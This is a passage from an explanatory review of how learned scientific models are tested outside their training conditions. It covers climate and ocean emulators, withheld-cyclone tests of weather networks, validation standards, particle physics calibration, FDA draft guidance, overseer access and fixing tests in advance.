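Testing an emulator on a warmed ocean changes the climate and also takes values outside the training range, so it is hard to tell which change caused a failure. In *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, Subel and Zanna (2026) chose the mid-Holocene, a climate that differs from the training climate but stays mostly within its range of values. The mid-Holocene was about 6,000 years ago, when the Earth's orbit gave the seasons a different timing and strength.

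Subel and Zanna trained an ocean emulator on 3,500 months of a preindustrial simulation by the physics-based model CESM2. The emulator predicts the next month's ocean temperature and salinity from their current values, the wind stress, the heat entering the surface and the sunlight. They then gave it the wind stress, heat and sunlight from CESM2's mid-Holocene simulation. In every region, at most 0.01% of the mid-Holocene temperatures and salinities lay outside the preindustrial range, compared with up to 0.7% in a simulation with doubled carbon dioxide.

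The heat entering the ocean depends partly on how warm the ocean already is, so these inputs contain part of the information the emulator is supposed to predict. To measure how much, Subel and Zanna built two models that take only the surface inputs, not the ocean's state. One is a linear formula fitted separately at each location, and the other is a network with the same design as the emulator. The table gives the correlation between each model's predicted change and the change in CESM2.

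| Change between the two climates | Emulator | Network without the ocean state | Linear formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal range, upper 500 m of the Pacific | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Size of fluctuations, upper 200 m worldwide | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Shape of strong El Niños below the surface | 0.89 | 0.88 | −0.03 |
| Average temperature, upper 1,000 m of the tropical Pacific | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.36 |

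Only the first two rows are evidence that the emulator learned something about how the ocean evolves. In the last two, a network given no information about the ocean's state does as well or better. Without that comparison, the emulator's correlation of 0.89 for El Niño would have looked like its best result. The emulator did come closer than the other network to the right strength and depth of the changes, although it still underestimated them. It reproduced 62% of the size of the temperature response in the Pacific, while the other network reproduced 38%.

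Between 200 and 1,000 m deep, where the ocean responds slowly, the emulator's pattern of temperature change was almost uncorrelated with CESM2's (0.01), because the emulator did not build up the gradual cooling that CESM2 produces. Subel and Zanna also changed the winds, heat and sunlight one at a time. The emulator's separate responses added up almost exactly to its response to all of them together (a correlation of 0.99). If these effects amplify or weaken one another in the ocean, as they may at high latitudes, the emulator does not reproduce this. Nobody has run CESM2 with the mid-Holocene changes applied separately, so the size of any such error is unknown.

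They then compared copies of each network saved at different stages of training. If a lower held-out error meant a better response to the new climate, error and skill would be strongly negatively correlated. Across four training runs, the rank correlation ranged from about +0.1 to +0.9 in the Pacific and from −0.5 to +0.7 in the Atlantic. In the two runs on preindustrial data, longer training made the response much worse. Its correlation with CESM2 in the Pacific fell from between 0.44 and 0.67 to an average of 0.21 in one run, and from between 0.64 and 0.70 to an average of 0.12 in the other. Developers commonly release the copy with the lowest held-out error, which could be one of the bad ones. Subel and Zanna report results from an earlier copy, and they could recognise the later decline only because they had the mid-Holocene answers.

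CESM2 supplied both the training data and the correct answers, so passing the test would show that an emulator had learned how CESM2's ocean responds to new conditions. The test could not reveal errors in CESM2 itself.

### Seasons as a substitute for climate change

Summer differs from winter in many of the ways that a warmer climate differs from the present one, and the record contains plenty of data from both seasons. In *No Epoch Like the Present*, Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026) therefore train networks on one season and test them on the others.

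They measure how different two seasons are by their energy distance:

2 × E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

Here X and X′ are random draws from one season, Y and Y′ are random draws from the other, and E is the average. Suppose winter days are either −5 or 5 °C and summer days either 15 or 25 °C, with equal probability. A winter day and a summer day differ by 20 degrees on average, and two days from the same season differ by 5, so the energy distance is 2 × 20 − 5 − 5 = 30. The distance is zero if the seasons are identical. The real calculation uses many variables at once.

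Some seasons are also harder to predict than others, so the researchers divide a network's error by the error of a network of the same type trained on the test season. If a winter-trained network has an error of 6 in summer and a summer-trained one has an error of 4, the relative error is 1.5.

They applied this to networks that predict the effects of clouds, radiation and other small-scale processes within a climate model's grid cells. The data came from a simulation that calculates clouds in detail. They trained seven designs, including five leading entries from a public competition, on each season in four regions, 336 networks in total. For every design, the relative error tended to rise with the energy distance (correlations of 0.34 to 0.54). The correlations measure how consistently the error rises, not how steeply, so they don't rank the designs by robustness.

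A smaller experiment on sunlight and heat radiation at the surface does rank the models by robustness. The most robust was a set of physical formulas that has only 38 adjustable numbers and treats clear and cloudy skies separately. Four small networks that divide the task in the same way, each receiving only the inputs relevant to its part, came second. Two ordinary networks were the least robust. The order was reversed for accuracy within the training season.

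The relative error can therefore favour a model that is equally bad everywhere. If the formulas' error goes from 10 to 11 and a network's from 4 to 6, the formulas have the better relative error but the worse predictions. Similarly, one of the ordinary networks in the experiment lost more accuracy than the robust models when the season changed, but was still more accurate in every season. The network is probably the better choice for predictions in a moderately different climate. The ranking might change in a very different climate, but the four seasons cannot show at what point.

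One study supports using seasons as a substitute for decades of climate change, at least for a fairly simple task. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues trained 200 small networks to predict monthly rainfall, once across seasons and once from 1979–1988 to 2019–2025. Networks that did better across seasons also tended to do better across decades, with a statistically significant relationship in three of the four regions. However, a network could pass the seasonal test by using the sun's height, which explains why summer is warm but not why carbon dioxide warms the Earth. These tests also score each prediction separately. The convection network that crashed its host model had looked accurate by that standard, so a pass would not show that a component works when its outputs affect its next inputs.

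### Storms kept out of training

Researchers can also withhold the strongest events from training. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet, a weather-forecasting network, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the record. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres, so the team removed every training example in which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which roughly corresponds to Category 3 to 5 cyclones. As a control, they trained other networks after removing the same number of examples at random but keeping all the strong storms.

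The test covered 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hPa. Networks trained on strong storms forecast these fairly well, though somewhat too weak. Forecasts from networks trained only on weaker storms barely went below 980 hPa. When the forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, these networks predicted that it would weaken. The amount of training data was not the problem, because the control networks did as well as those trained on everything.

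These networks forecast storm tracks, weaker cyclones and ordinary weather worldwide as well as the others did, so a standard held-out score would not have revealed the problem. Nothing in the forecasts showed it either. People in the storm's path would have prepared for a moderate Category 3 storm.

The training data still included low pressures in the large storms of the middle latitudes, but these did not help, probably because such storms work differently. Tropical cyclones draw their energy from condensing moisture, and their pressure and wind are much more closely related. Strong tropical cyclones from another ocean helped. Networks trained without strong western Pacific storms predicted that all the tested storms there would intensify, and they matched the fully trained networks on three of 13.

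Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, used this distinction to explain an apparent success at extrapolation. In April 2024, a storm brought 60 mm of rain in 12 hours to the area around Dubai, almost twice the 33 mm maximum for that area in the training data. GraphCast and another network, AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. But the training data included many storms of the same type elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with as much rain or more. The researchers call learning from such events translocation, and they found no evidence that the networks had extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai. Retraining both networks from scratch without the similar storms would have been a more direct test, but they did not do this, and it would have been very expensive.

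A correct forecast of a local record does not prove that a network can extrapolate beyond its training data, because it may have learned from similar events elsewhere. In a warmer climate, a heatwave in Paris may resemble past ones in Madrid, but for the hottest places on Earth, the network has no examples from hotter places to learn from.

Within about 200 km of a cyclone's centre, FourCastNet's winds also did not balance the pressure as they should, even in networks trained on all the storms. By contrast, GraphCast's winds stayed close to balance when researchers moderately changed its cyclone feature. Two newer networks, FGN and GenCast, did better in a related test. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that both reproduced how wind and pressure vary together in cyclones, once the researchers had corrected for differences in the overall strength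 of each. FGN also predicted the positions of about 90% of 41 storms better than the leading physics-based system. Both networks still tended to underestimate the strongest winds.

More suitable training data can reduce this weakness. WeatherNext Cyclones, the system in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, was trained on a cyclone database as well as atmospheric data, and it predicts intensity better than specialised regional models. This is a major practical advance, but the database includes very strong past cyclones, so these forecasts may not require extrapolation. Nobody has yet shown that the newer networks would pass the test that FourCastNet failed. That test covered only one network and one kind of event, although Sun and colleagues expect other networks that learn in the same way to fail too.

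An advantage of testing on withheld storms is that the correct answer does not come from a climate model's projection. Passing would have shown that a network can infer strong storms from weak ones. The reference is still imperfect, because the ERA5 reanalysis underestimates the peak winds of cyclones.

### Disturbances with a known outcome

Theory can provide answers that depend on neither a climate model nor the record. In 2024, Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam tested the weather network Pangu-Weather against theory. They started from the average state of a season, which never occurs as weather, and added a single local disturbance. When they heated a patch of the tropical atmosphere, the winds around it formed the pattern that theorists had derived decades earlier. When they changed the pressure pattern without changing the winds, the two moved towards balance within hours. A weak low-pressure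 area over the subtropical Atlantic grew into a hurricane if it started deep enough, but not if they removed all moisture from the air.

The moisture experiment is particularly informative because no weather record contains a completely dry atmosphere. A network that only continued familiar cloudless or stormy patterns would have been unlikely to stop the hurricane. The agreement also probably does not come from an error shared with climate models, because the theory does not use their uncertain cloud components. But the theory covers only a few simple cases, and the starting states were averages of the present climate, so passing these tests would not show that a network responds correctly to seas 4 K warmer.

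Researchers later extended the method to climate emulators by warming one patch of ocean at a time and calculating how the planet's energy balance changes. Subel and Zanna mention that the emulators' results still differ from the physics-based reference model's. This version is closer to what climate scientists need, but theory no longer provides an independent answer to check the emulators against.

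In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) calculate small changes to the starting conditions of a real hurricane that make a weather model turn it into an extreme one. In their main example, Hurricane Fiona of 2022 takes a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012, and its pressure falls more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. Such storms could help emergency planners, but only if the model responds correctly to the altered start. A search for extreme outcomes may find states where the model is wrong. Running a physics-based model from the same altered start would be a useful check.

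### Built-in equations and simulated warm climates

The equations of motion in a hybrid model such as NeuralGCM are the same in every climate, so only its learned part has to extrapolate. This is a good reason to expect hybrids to do better outside the record, and NeuralGCM responded plausibly to the warmed oceans. But it was the only hybrid in the comparison, and the fully learned DLESyM also came close to GFDL-CM4. The other fully learned emulators did worse, possibly for reasons unrelated to the missing equations. Developers could test this more directly by training the same network with and without the solver.

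The learned part of a hybrid model can also fail. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues tested seven designs meant for use inside conventional climate models across seasons, and all seven lost accuracy as conditions changed. NeuralGCM's solver does not guarantee realistic cyclones either. The versions in AIMIP use grid cells about 300 km wide, which are too coarse to represent the region near a cyclone's centre where FourCastNet's winds were out of balance.

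Developers can make extrapolation easier by choosing inputs that change little between climates. Air that is 4 K warmer can hold about 30% more water vapour, so a network that takes the amount of vapour as input will receive values above its training range. Relative humidity, the amount of vapour as a share of the maximum the air can hold, changes much less. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues list such transformations among the methods that have improved predictions for changed climates.

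The more common remedy is to add simulated warm climates to the training data, which worked fairly well for ACE2-SHiELD. However, the added climates have to contain what the emulator lacks. Subel and Zanna also trained an ocean emulator on the mid-Holocene alone and tested it on preindustrial conditions. It reproduced much the same tropical changes as the first emulator and also failed to build up slow changes in the deep ocean.

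An emulator trained on one physics-based model's simulation of a 4 K warmer world will match that simulation, including its mistakes, just as ACE2-SHiELD reproduced the excess of hot days in SHiELD. Such a match therefore doesn't show that the emulator is right about a warmer climate. A stricter test would train the emulator on warm climates from several physics-based models and compare it with another model that was withheld entirely. Even then, the emulator could pass by learning an error that all of the models share, such as too much warming high above the tropics.

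## What validation standards ask for

Engineers wrote standards for deciding how far to trust computer simulations long before anyone trained a neural network to replace one. Several groups have since adapted these standards to learned models. Almost nobody is obliged to follow the adapted versions, and only some of the tests they recommend would show that a model had learned a lookalike instead of the true law.

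### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a program solves its equations correctly, from validation, which checks that they are the right equations for the intended use. A glacier simulation can pass verification but fail validation if it accurately solves the wrong law of friction. It can also contain the right law but fail verification because of a programming error.

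Verification needs no measurements. Suppose an engineer is testing a program that solves the equation u″ = f(x) on a grid. The engineer picks a solution, such as u = sin x, works out that f must be −sin x, and gives the program that f. With a common type of method, the error should fall by a factor of four each time the engineer halves the grid spacing. If it falls more slowly even on fine grids, the program probably has a bug. For problems without a known solution, engineers can estimate the error from two runs. If the same type of program gives a glacier's speed as 104 metres per year on one grid and 101 on a grid twice as fine, the remaining error should be about a third of the change, so the exact answer is about 100.

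Jakeman and colleagues explain why this is difficult with learned models. For most neural networks, nobody knows how fast the error should fall as the training data grow. Developers have no standard way to enlarge a network along with its data, and training can settle on a poor fit. If the error stops falling, the developer can't easily tell whether a bug is the cause. Most developers run a held-out test instead. Jakeman and colleagues consider that insufficient and recommend repeating the training with different data samples and random starting values. They also suggest generating artificial data from a known model and checking whether training recovers that model.

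The distinction between verification and validation is less clear when nobody has written down equations. If a network learned from a glacier solver, comparing it with the solver is a kind of verification, and comparing it with the real glacier is validation. A climate emulator trained on ERA5 has only its training data in place of equations, so a good score on held-out ERA5 data can be mistaken for both checks. Machine-learning researchers also often use "validation data" to mean the data they use to choose between versions of a model, which adds to the confusion.

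### Sixteen recommendations and a checklist

Jakeman and colleagues make 16 recommendations: four on defining the problem, two on verification, three on validation, and seven on documenting, testing and explaining the model throughout its development. The recommendations are voluntary, though the researchers hope journals and funders will adopt them.

Some of the recommendations would help expose a lookalike. Developers should state the conditions in which they validated a model and those in which people will use it, so that readers can see any extrapolation. They should report how much the results depend on the random numbers used in training. Retraining with different random numbers could reveal that different functions fit the data equally well, but only if developers compare the retrained networks under new conditions. Developers should also explain how the model makes its predictions,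 so that experts can compare the explanation with established science.

Another recommendation is to estimate every source of uncertainty in a prediction, including the difference between the model's structure and reality. A lookalike's departure from the intended law is one such difference. But Jakeman and colleagues acknowledge that validation can assess this error only partly, because experiments rarely cover all the conditions of use. They also acknowledge that reliable methods for purely learned models still require significant research. A developer could therefore follow all 16 recommendations, report that this uncertainty is unknown, and still release a lookalike.

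Many researchers do less validation than is recommended. Jakeman and colleagues cite a review of more than 140 highly cited environmental papers that used machine learning. Of these, 37.8% did not compare their method with any other machine-learning method, and only 14.9% compared it with several.

An older checklist, REFORMS, covers all sciences that use machine learning. Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and 17 other researchers published it in 2024, after Kapoor and Narayanan had found a common error, called leakage, in papers from 17 fields. Leakage occurs when information about the test data gets into the training, for example when the same patient appears in both the training and test data. REFORMS has 32 questions on matters such as researchers' data, code, leakage and the limits of their claims. Answering them can expose an inflated held-out score. But a lookalike can have a high held-out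 score without any such error, so only the questions about how far the findings generalise are likely to help detect one.

### Physical tests for climate models

Climate scientists have compared physics-based models under common rules for about four decades. *Recommendations for Comprehensive and Independent Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Earth System Models* (Ullrich, Barnes and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this practice to learned models. It recommends that developers use existing evaluation software, run simplified tests, compare learned models with other types of model, agree on a common framework, and let a trusted independent party manage the comparisons. These recommendations are also voluntary, but they come with a list of specific tests.

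The simplest sanity checks require that the total mass of the air must stay constant, no grid cell may contain a negative amount of water vapour, and air near the ground must not hold more vapour than is physically possible. But Ullrich and colleagues point out that conserving mass and energy puts no useful limit on how much the planet warms in response to carbon dioxide.

A more demanding test checks how quantities change together. For each degree of warming, atmospheric water vapour should increase by about 7%, but global rainfall by only 1% to 2%. In a world 4 K warmer, that means about 31% more vapour and 4% to 8% more rain. Suppose an emulator learned from daily weather that rain increases in proportion to vapour. It might predict today's rainfall well, but it would predict about 31% more rain in the warmer world and fail the test.

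Another test checks whether effects travel too fast. The evaluator disturbs the air at one point in a nearly steady flow and checks how far the effects spread. Pressure disturbances can travel no faster than sound, and smoke can travel no faster than the wind carrying it. Conventional solvers mostly have these limits built in, but a network can let a disturbance at any point on the globe affect any other. The test is weaker for models with long time steps. Sound travels about 7,300 km in six hours, so a network with six-hour steps could wrongly let a pressure disturbance in Paris affect New York within one step and still pass. The smoke test is stricter because smoke in a wind of 100 metres per second travels only about 2,200 km in that time.

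Ullrich and colleagues also ran an idealised test on SFNO, a neural network that forecasts weather, starting it from an artificial atmosphere that was the same at every longitude. The network produced the expected kind of wave, but the outlines of real mountains and continents soon appeared in its output, because its training data had always included them. This would hardly matter for simulating the next century, when the mountains will be in the same places, but it could matter for an ice age, when ice sheets up to several kilometres thick changed the shape of the land.

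Some traditional tests are hard to apply to a network. Modellers often switch off one process, such as moisture, and compare the result with a known solution. A network may have no separate part for moisture, and if its developers retrain it on dry data, they are testing a different network. Ullrich and colleagues accept that researchers may never know for certain whether a learned climate model is right for the right reasons. They suggest also checking whether its projections fall within the range of existing models, but warn against assuming that the learned model is at fault if they fall outside it.

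### Errors that matter in particle physics

Particle physicists usually infer a new particle from a statistical excess among many collisions, and they use machine learning at nearly every step. The *VERaiPHY* article series aims to set statistical standards for this work. One article in the series, *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026), argues that how much verification a model needs depends on where its output enters the analysis.

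Suppose a network selects collisions that contain a certain particle, and 1,000 such collisions occur. If the network finds 60% of them in both simulations and real data, 600 pass. Physicists divide by the simulated rate, 0.6, and correctly get 1,000. A better network would make the result more precise, but this one does not bias it. Suppose another network finds 80% in simulations by recognising a quirk of the simulation program, but only 60% in real data. Again 600 pass, but the physicists divide by 0.8 and get 750.

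The second network is a lookalike. Grosso and colleagues consider this type of error particularly insidious because standard validation may miss it, since simulated test data contain the same quirk as the training data. Physicists can correct the network's efficiency with independent real data, but they must make assumptions about those data, such as that they contain no new particles. The correction also often depends on fewer quantities than the network used, so it may not remove every difference between simulation and reality.

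Grosso and colleagues do not require an explanation of such a network's individual decisions once it has been properly calibrated, but they do require one when a network detects an unexpected excess, because a statistical test alone does not distinguish a new particle from a faulty detector. If most of the unusual collisions come from one part of the detector, a fault is more likely.

*VERaiPHY*'s introduction sets a stricter standard for results that claim to reveal a law. A network that reproduced all the data perfectly might implicitly encode how strongly the Higgs boson interacts with itself. To be useful to fundamental physics, that knowledge would have to be expressed as a theory that names the constituents, symmetries and interactions involved. No prediction test can show that a model meets this requirement for a readable law.

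### A regulator's draft

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more power than the researchers who wrote these recommendations, because it decides whether companies may sell a drug. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes seven steps for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality:

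1. Define the question that the model will help answer.
2. Define the model's exact role, called its context of use.
3. Assess the risk of relying on it.
4. Plan how to establish its credibility.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for its role.

The risk depends on how much influence the model has and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one of FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model's output alone determines which trial participants may go home after a dose. The model's influence and the possible harm are both high, so the risk is high. In another, a model checks how full vials of medicine are. A wrong volume could also be serious, but the model has less influence because the manufacturer measures a sample from every batch without relying on it, so the risk is medium.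 FDA expects stricter tests and more detail for riskier models.

The first three steps draw on ASME V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers for physics-based models of medical devices. FDA adopted the standard's concepts of the question of interest, the context of use and model risk, which apply to any model because they concern the decision the model supports. For the remaining steps, the draft has its own list of information about the model, its training data and its tests.

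FDA wants test data that are independent of the training data, such as data from a different clinical trial or health care system. Such a test would probably have exposed the pneumonia network that recognised hospitals, but not one that relied on a habit common to all hospitals, such as how staff position sick patients. In the draft, FDA does not specifically ask companies to alter inputs or disable parts of a model, although either step might reveal such a shortcut. It does recommend monitoring some models after approval, especially in manufacturing. Monitoring can catch a lookalike when conditions change, but only after the model is in use.

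The draft does not cover drug discovery, so it does not apply when researchers use AlphaFold 3 and similar models to look for new drugs. Errors there can waste years of work, but potential drugs go through laboratory and clinical tests before they reach patients.

FDA does not appear to have finalised the draft, and even a final version would not be binding. In January 2026, FDA (2026) and the European Medicines Agency released ten shared principles for AI in drug development. RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* reports that FDA's drug centre has added AI guidance to its plans. In November, FDA's website (2026) still described a regulatory framework as a key priority, but used "super intelligence", the term a presidential order has substituted for AI. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that several senior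 officials responsible for AI have left. Tala Fakhouri, listed in the draft as a contact for questions, told Bilodeau that it was unclear who was leading the agency-wide work.

Companies still have a strong reason to follow the draft, because FDA can decide that a model's results are not credible enough to support an application.

### The fields compared

The table shows what the main benchmarks and guidance in each field currently call for. The last column lists tests that are not yet routine but would address weaknesses found so far.

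| Field | Claim made for the model | Minimum test now expected | Test still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equation finding | The formula is the law behind the data | Recovery of known formulas (SRBench, ERBench) | Problems where a variable is missing or no short formula exists |
| Law discovery by language models | The model infers laws instead of recalling them | Recovery of altered laws (NewtonBench, SciLaws-Bench) | New measurements that could refute the submitted law |
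| Molecular simulation | Long simulations are physically correct | Low held-out error, plus physical tests (Matbench Discovery, MLIP Arena, MLIPAudit) | Comparison with laboratory measurements for many materials |
| Fluid simulation | The network can replace a solver | Low error on held-out solver runs (no agreed benchmark) | Unfamiliar grids and conditions, with a good solver for comparison |
| Climate emulation | The emulator responds correctly to warming | Agreement with recent decades, plus warmed oceans (AIMIP) | Separate changes in sea temperature and carbon dioxide, checked against several models |
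| Particle physics | The excess is a real signal | Calibration on independent data (no shared benchmark) | A standard check for reliance on quirks of the simulation |
| Drug decisions | The model is credible for one stated decision | Accuracy on independent test data (no shared benchmark) | Altered inputs that remove a suspected shortcut |

Molecular simulation has the most developed tests of physical behaviour, partly because its checks are easy to run. The claim made for climate emulators is harder to test. In drug regulation, the FDA specifies who should plan, document and judge the evidence, but largely leaves the choice of tests to be decided case by case.

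### What an overseer needs

An outside overseer could be a regulator, a journal or an independent laboratory. The tests it can run depend on what the developer provides.

| Access | What an overseer can do with it |
|---|---|
| A detailed description of the training data | Check whether a test really lies outside them |
| The right to run the model on chosen inputs | Freeze carbon dioxide, warm the oceans, alter a binding site |
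| The model's weights (its adjustable numbers) | Calculate sensitivities, train probes, disable parts |
| The training data, the training program and enough computing power | Retrain without certain events or inputs, or with other random numbers |

An overseer needs at least a description of the training data. Without one, the forecast of record rain near Dubai would have looked like successful extrapolation. "ERA5, 1979 to 2014" is a sufficient description because anyone can download ERA5, but "a large collection of protein structures" is too vague to help.

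Letting an overseer choose the inputs probably allows the most testing for the least disclosure. For example, an overseer could have held carbon dioxide constant in ACE2-ERA5 without seeing the weights. But the developer has to allow unusual inputs, because a web service that accepts only today's weather would rule out most of these tests.

Access to a model's weights makes some tests practical that would otherwise take too long. An emulator with 40 variables at 64,800 grid points has about 2.6 million inputs. Without the weights, an overseer would have to run it about 2.6 million times to measure how one output responds to each input. With them, standard software can calculate all those responses in roughly the time of a few runs. An overseer with the weights can also change something inside the network, such as the cyclone feature in GraphCast.

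Tests that require retraining the model take the most compute, but they are sometimes the only conclusive ones. For instance, testing FourCastNet on the strongest cyclones required training new versions without such storms.

Ullrich and colleagues ask developers to release their code and trained models, give access to data, and document where the data came from. Jakeman and colleagues also ask for the scripts that reproduce the results. The FDA mostly asks for descriptions, with more detail for riskier models. A reviewer can notice an obvious gap in the evidence from a description, but can't use it to run an ablation.

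### Fixing the tests in advance

The tests and the pass mark must also be set before anyone sees the results. Suppose a flawed model has a 5% chance of passing any one test by luck. If its developer tries 20 independent tests, the model has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, chance of passing at least one. If the developer publishes only the successes, readers can't tell how many tests the model failed.

Choosing a model can cause the same problem. For example, a developer who used the mid-Holocene answers to pick the best version of an ocean emulator would need a different climate for the final test.

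The FDA encourages companies to discuss their plan with the agency before carrying it out, and the final report should describe any deviations. Particle physicists have a similar practice called blind analysis, in which they settle their methods before looking at the part of the data that could contain a signal. Grosso and colleagues want the same rule for AI agents that carry out whole analyses, with the agent using only simulated data to improve its method and the real data kept for the final test. Such agents can try far more variations than a person would, so they have more opportunities to fit a chance pattern in the data. Flek (2026) warns in *The Model Says Yes. Now What?* that scientific agents can produce results that are "convincing, but not always plausible".

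A model's pass mark should depend on the decision it will inform. Jakeman and colleagues give the example of a sea-level prediction that must be precise to within 1% of its average value. They admit that such limits are subjective and that developers and users have to agree on them. This is another reason to set the limits early, because a developer who has already seen an error of 3% is likely to find 3% acceptable.

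### Cost, secrecy and teaching to the test

Many of these tests take little computing time because learned models are fast. An existing climate emulator, for example, can quickly be run with carbon dioxide held constant or with warmer oceans. Retraining a model and running the physics-based simulations needed for comparison take much longer. An independent organisation could run those simulations once and share them, and the FDA's approach of setting lower requirements for low-risk models would further reduce the work. Retraining the largest models may still take too much computing time for a routine test. In that case, developers could at least leave some extreme events out of the original training data, although the resulting model may be less useful.

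An overseer does not have to publish the weights and data it sees, which companies may also object are trade secrets. FDA's draft allows some companies to keep their credibility reports and show them on request, for instance during an inspection. An overseer could also send altered inputs to the developer and receive only the outputs, or run its own tests on the developer's computers. These arrangements protect the secrets reasonably well, but other scientists cannot repeat the tests, so the public has to trust the overseer. That is a considerable drawback for a model that informs public decisions about the climate.

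The objection that developers will learn to pass the tests, which Ullrich and colleagues call "metric hacking", is harder to answer. They reply that developers who have to report every score can hardly optimise all of them at once, and that a model optimised to pass well-designed tests will be more consistent with physics anyway.

The first reply is fairly convincing. The second works only for tests that a model cannot pass by a trick, such as rescaling the simulated dye after every step. Grosso and colleagues similarly argue that training a model to withstand known kinds of failure may do nothing to protect it from unexpected ones.

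Keeping the tests secret, as ERBench does with its formulas, would help, but Ullrich and colleagues want developers to agree on common tests, which is difficult if they can't see them. A compromise is to publish the types of test and the pass marks but keep the particular cases secret. Climate modellers could know, for example, that an evaluator will change sea temperature and carbon dioxide separately, but not by how much or in which regions. The evaluator would have to replace the cases regularly, because developers learn something about them from each score.
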